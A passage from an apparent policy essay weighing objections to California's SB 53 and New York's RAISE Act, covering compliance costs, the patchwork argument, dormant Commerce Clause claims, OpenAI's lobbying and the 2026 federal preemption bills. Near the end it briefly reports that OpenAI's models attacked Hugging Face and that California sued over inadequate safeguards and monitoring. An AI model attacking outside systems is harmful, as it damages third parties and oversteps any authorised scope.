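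Critics also argue that even a modest burden helps the largest companies, because they can bear it most easily. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) argues that this leads to slower innovation, because rules keep new firms out and established firms then have less reason to pursue technology that would disrupt their own business. Frazier had also warned that labs still below a threshold would spend money preparing to cross it, and that a $10 million fine could destroy a smaller lab. For the lab in the example, $10 million is about 7% of the cost of one training run, so the fine would hurt the lab but probably not destroy it.

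SB 53 largely avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a new competitor with less revenue has less to do than OpenAI or Google. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's proposals on these grounds in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller ones. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the text of SB 53 supports his claim.

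The thresholds may cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell to a quarter of its present level, 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million, and many more startups could afford to become frontier developers, though at first they would have only the lighter duties. California's working group also warned that tests based on a whole company's size, such as the revenue test, could catch a large business in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which Frazier praised, but only the legislature can adopt them. RAISE as passed had no such review, so Mowshowitz's estimate of a "handful" of companies was fair for 2025 but is less reliable for later years.

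### Whether companies would leave

Opponents also predicted that companies would move away. A group of investors said the RAISE Act would make it harder for New York to attract and keep AI companies, according to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*. The signatories of the May letter thought developers might hesitate to offer advanced tools in the state. Mowshowitz dismissed similar warnings about California as "Obvious Nonsense".

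Moving an office out of New York would have done little to help a company avoid RAISE. As passed, the bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a lab that moved to Texas would still have had to comply if it served customers in New York. Avoiding paperwork that cost perhaps half a million dollars would have meant giving up a market of about 20 million people. Startups that the bill did not cover had no reason to move.

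A lab might have held back a particular model if it feared a court order under the release ban, so the threat had a little credibility in New York. It had much less in California, where SB 53 has no such ban. OpenAI warned against SB 53 in 2025 but was asking the state to toughen it a year later.

The American Innovators Network also softened its tone after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, director Vanessa Day said the group shared the law's intent and welcomed amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech". Her remaining concern was that small developers would face a "growing patchwork" of state rules.

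## The objection that state laws create a patchwork

A company could find SB 53 and the RAISE Act bearable one at a time and still object to meeting fifty versions of them at once. Adam Thierer, in testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, warned against a "patchwork of confusing and costly parochial AI policies" and said that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". The argument has four steps:

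1. AI is a national market, because a developer trains one model and offers it in every state.
2. States that act separately will write different rules.
3. Meeting different rules at once is expensive, especially for small companies.
4. Congress should therefore write one rule for the whole country, and the states should wait until it does.

Few people dispute that the market is national. Even Charlie Bullock (2025), whose essay *AI Federalism* opposes sweeping federal bans on state AI laws, accepts that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulating of frontier AI.

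People who predict that state rules will differ usually start by counting bills. Thierer cited more than 1,000 across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. The policy writer Dean Ball, who favors federal preemption, sorted through them in the summer of 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* and found that the vast majority were nothing to worry about. Many only required an agency to write a report or penalized things that were already illegal. "Several dozen" would regulate AI, and the only two Ball knew of that dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models were SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly matched. But Ball also warned that later legislatures could easily tighten both laws, which could make them differ more.

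State laws that differ only in strictness are easier to comply with than laws that conflict. From January 2027, a lab will have 15 days to report a serious incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. It can write one report within 72 hours and send it to both states. It can also publish a single safety framework that meets the stricter wording. The burden therefore depends mainly on the strictest rule, and each additional state that requires a copy adds only a little. The burden would grow much faster if one state required what another prohibited, or if courts in different states interpreted the same vague sentence differently.

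A better version of the objection is that if every lab has to follow the strictest state, that state's legislators are making policy for people who can't vote for them. According to Salib's reply to Frazier in Lawfare (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein worried that one state's view of the risks might not represent the country's. This was a serious objection to RAISE as passed, because a New York court could have blocked a release that the rest of the country wanted. But people in Texas lose almost nothing when California requires a lab to publish a plan, so the objection is weak against that kind of requirement.

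Salib answered that preferring uniform rules is a good habit, but one to drop when it stops producing better law. Bullock added that cities were the first to regulate electric power, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Railroads, aviation and telecommunications followed a similar course, and Congress overrode particular kinds of state law once it had decided what it wanted instead. If the states had waited for Congress each time, nobody would have regulated these industries in their early years.

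### The constitutional version

Some opponents argue that the Constitution already forbids such laws. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make this case for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Some courts also strike down state laws that control business taking place entirely outside the state.

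Perault and Ramaswamy thought RAISE as passed was vulnerable on both counts. The bill covered any model deployed in New York, so a lab in Washington State might be liable because someone else had built a New York service on its model. A lab that publishes its weights can't keep them out of one state. A lab also couldn't write a safety framework for New York alone, since it provides the same model to everyone.

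The main obstacle to Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though it affected farmers as far away as North Carolina. The Court noted that producers could change all their farms, change only some, or stop selling in California. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers have none of these options and can't easily pass on their costs, because many AI products are free.

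That is a real difference, but the RAISE Act's estimated cost is also much lower. The pork rules would have cost producers an estimated $290 million to $348 million. Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act is about $560,000 per developer in the first year, so ten developers would pay $5.6 million, or about 2% of the lower pork figure. A court would be unlikely to call that cost "clearly excessive" unless the law did almost no good.

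Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the RAISE Act would do almost no good, writing that it lacks even "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use". Yet they also quote its requirement to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and warn that it could stop a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They can reasonably call those provisions unwise, but they can't reasonably claim that the act lacks them.

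The amendments removed the release ban, which was the part of the bill most exposed to a constitutional challenge. A challenge to the rest could still succeed, since four of the nine justices sided with the pork producers. Nobody appears to have brought one against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, used the patchwork argument to make a specific request. He asked California to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had either signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code spells out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code, and had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal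 testing body, evaluate its models.

Lehane wrote that this would prevent duplication and inconsistency. He argued that federal testers had access to sensitive information and national security expertise that no state could match, and that inconsistent rules for American companies would help their Chinese rivals.

Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI #14* that the request was "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all". A developer would only have to sign the Code, not follow it. The letter also never explained why either substitute would achieve what SB 53 was meant to achieve. Miles Brundage's notes on the letter explain how each substitute falls short:

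- **The Code of Practice** requires developers to publish safety documents only where this is "necessary", while SB 53 requires it outright. If a company broke the Code and the EU let it pass, California could do nothing. The company could also offer Californians models that did not meet the Code.
- **An agreement with CAISI** is voluntary, and OpenAI could leave it at any time. CAISI is not a regulator, and in 2025 it had about 12 technical staff.

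Brundage and Mowshowitz had the stronger argument. Lehane was probably right that a state can't test models for national security risks as well as the federal government can, but SB 53 did not require California to test any models. It required developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents. Any overlap with the Code also makes SB 53 easier to comply with, because a company can reuse much of what it has written for Europe.

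A more modest request would have been for California to accept other rules at least as strict as its own. SB 53 as signed does this for incident reports, but not for safety frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules then satisfies the state's reporting requirement. *OpenAI #15* quotes a later statement in which Lehane praised the final bill for "a clearer path to harmonize California's standards with federal ones".

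Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI called for federal leadership without describing any federal law. He wrote that the only federal proposal ever to gain much support was to ban the states from acting while the federal government still did nothing. This was a fair description in September 2025. That May, the House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost all state AI laws, and Bullock agrees that it would have replaced them "with nothing". Supporters then cut the ban to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

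### The charge of bad faith

Mowshowitz also called the letter "deeply bad faith", and the subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode strengthened that opinion of it. According to Calvin, a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home at dinner time while SB 53 was still under debate. One of its nine requests was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

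Jason Kwon called the subpoena routine and said OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. He defended the word "all" as standard language that lawyers then negotiate down. Mowshowitz cited the letter as proof that OpenAI had opposed the bill. He was willing to consider the journalist Timothy Lee's more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. But he thought Kwon had undermined that explanation by defending the request instead of apologizing.

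Kwon's claim about SB 53 is true only in a narrow sense. In the letter, OpenAI did not name the bill or ask for a veto, but it proposed an exemption that would have freed it from the bill's requirements. Still, a company can use a sound argument cynically, so the patchwork objection has to be judged by what the states and Congress have done since.

### How the state laws converged

Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a text almost identical to SB 53, which she at first treated as her best offer, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The legislators won back their 72-hour deadline and gained the new oversight office. Companies must also report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and their frameworks must describe in "detail" how they will "handle" risks, where California's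 law says "approach" rather than "handle". The sponsors lost the release ban and the threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered some Chinese labs with little revenue.

The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the outcome as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". New York largely avoided a patchwork by giving up the strongest parts of its bill. When states harmonize by copying, the first law can set the standard for the rest, and SB 53 had already lost its audits by then. Bores was more optimistic and said New York had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

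The forecasts that Mowshowitz quoted in June 2025 gave little weight to a law with negotiated amendments. The model o3-pro put the chance of that outcome at only 15%, so equal odds on an unchanged law, an amended law and no law would have been a better forecast. The model correctly predicted that Hochul would probably sign something, and with more confidence than the prediction market Manifold, which put the chance at 57%. One result can't show whether a forecaster is any good, but Mowshowitz's readers had little warning that the text he was explaining might never take effect.

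Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls required transparency "the right starting point". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core priorities in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an "emerging consensus".

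The predicted divergence among state laws on frontier models has mostly not happened so far. But three laws are a small sample, and all three states have Democratic governors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Texas or Florida would write. The patchwork objection is stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier-model laws. Ball was much more alarmed by state laws on AI in mental health care, some of which seemed impossible for a developer to obey.

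### What happened in Washington

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Under the order, the Commerce Department also had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The department missed the deadline, and the list was still not public more than a month later, when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

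The lawsuit in that title is about a different kind of law. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block a Colorado law that requires companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some forms of discrimination meant to promote diversity. Jenner & Block noted that the federal complaint did not mention effects on other states, so it did not test the patchwork argument.

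The main 2026 proposals in Congress all offer federal rules in exchange for blocking state laws, unlike the ban proposed in 2025, which offered none.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | A ban on enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five |
| House draft, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | A three-year ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
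| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents | A single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes; the government could block unsafe releases | Federal law would override state AI laws |

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the House draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the draft as trading federal duties for a pause in state lawmaking. Seven weeks later the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents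 as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The revised bill overrides less state law than the draft, which helped win over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Capitol Releases.

The Senate version is the least certain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it and had not published a text. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

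Mowshowitz's reply to OpenAI does not work against these bills. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory audits go further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the Senate's proposed power to block releases resembles the provision that New York gave up. A defender of the state laws now has to compare them with a federal bill duty by duty. Bullock sensibly suggests that Congress should override only the kinds of state law that it replaces. By that standard, a federal bill with transparency rules could displace California's transparency rules but should leave the state's whistleblower protections alone unless the bill supplies its own. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

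These bills also weaken the case for telling states to wait. According to CSIS, the core elements of the state laws are an inspiration for a possible federal law, so Congress would have had less to work from if California and New York had waited.

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped waiting for Washington to act. In August 2026 it asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier the company had wanted California to accept other governments' rules in place of the state's own, but now it was asking California to go further than other states, a step toward a patchwork. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, suspected that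 the costs would create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but said the protections might be needed anyway.

On 15 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the case rests on California's general laws against deceiving or endangering the public, a federal law that overrode only SB 53 would not have prevented the suit. Companies that want a single national rulebook for AI could still face legal action from the attorney general of any state.
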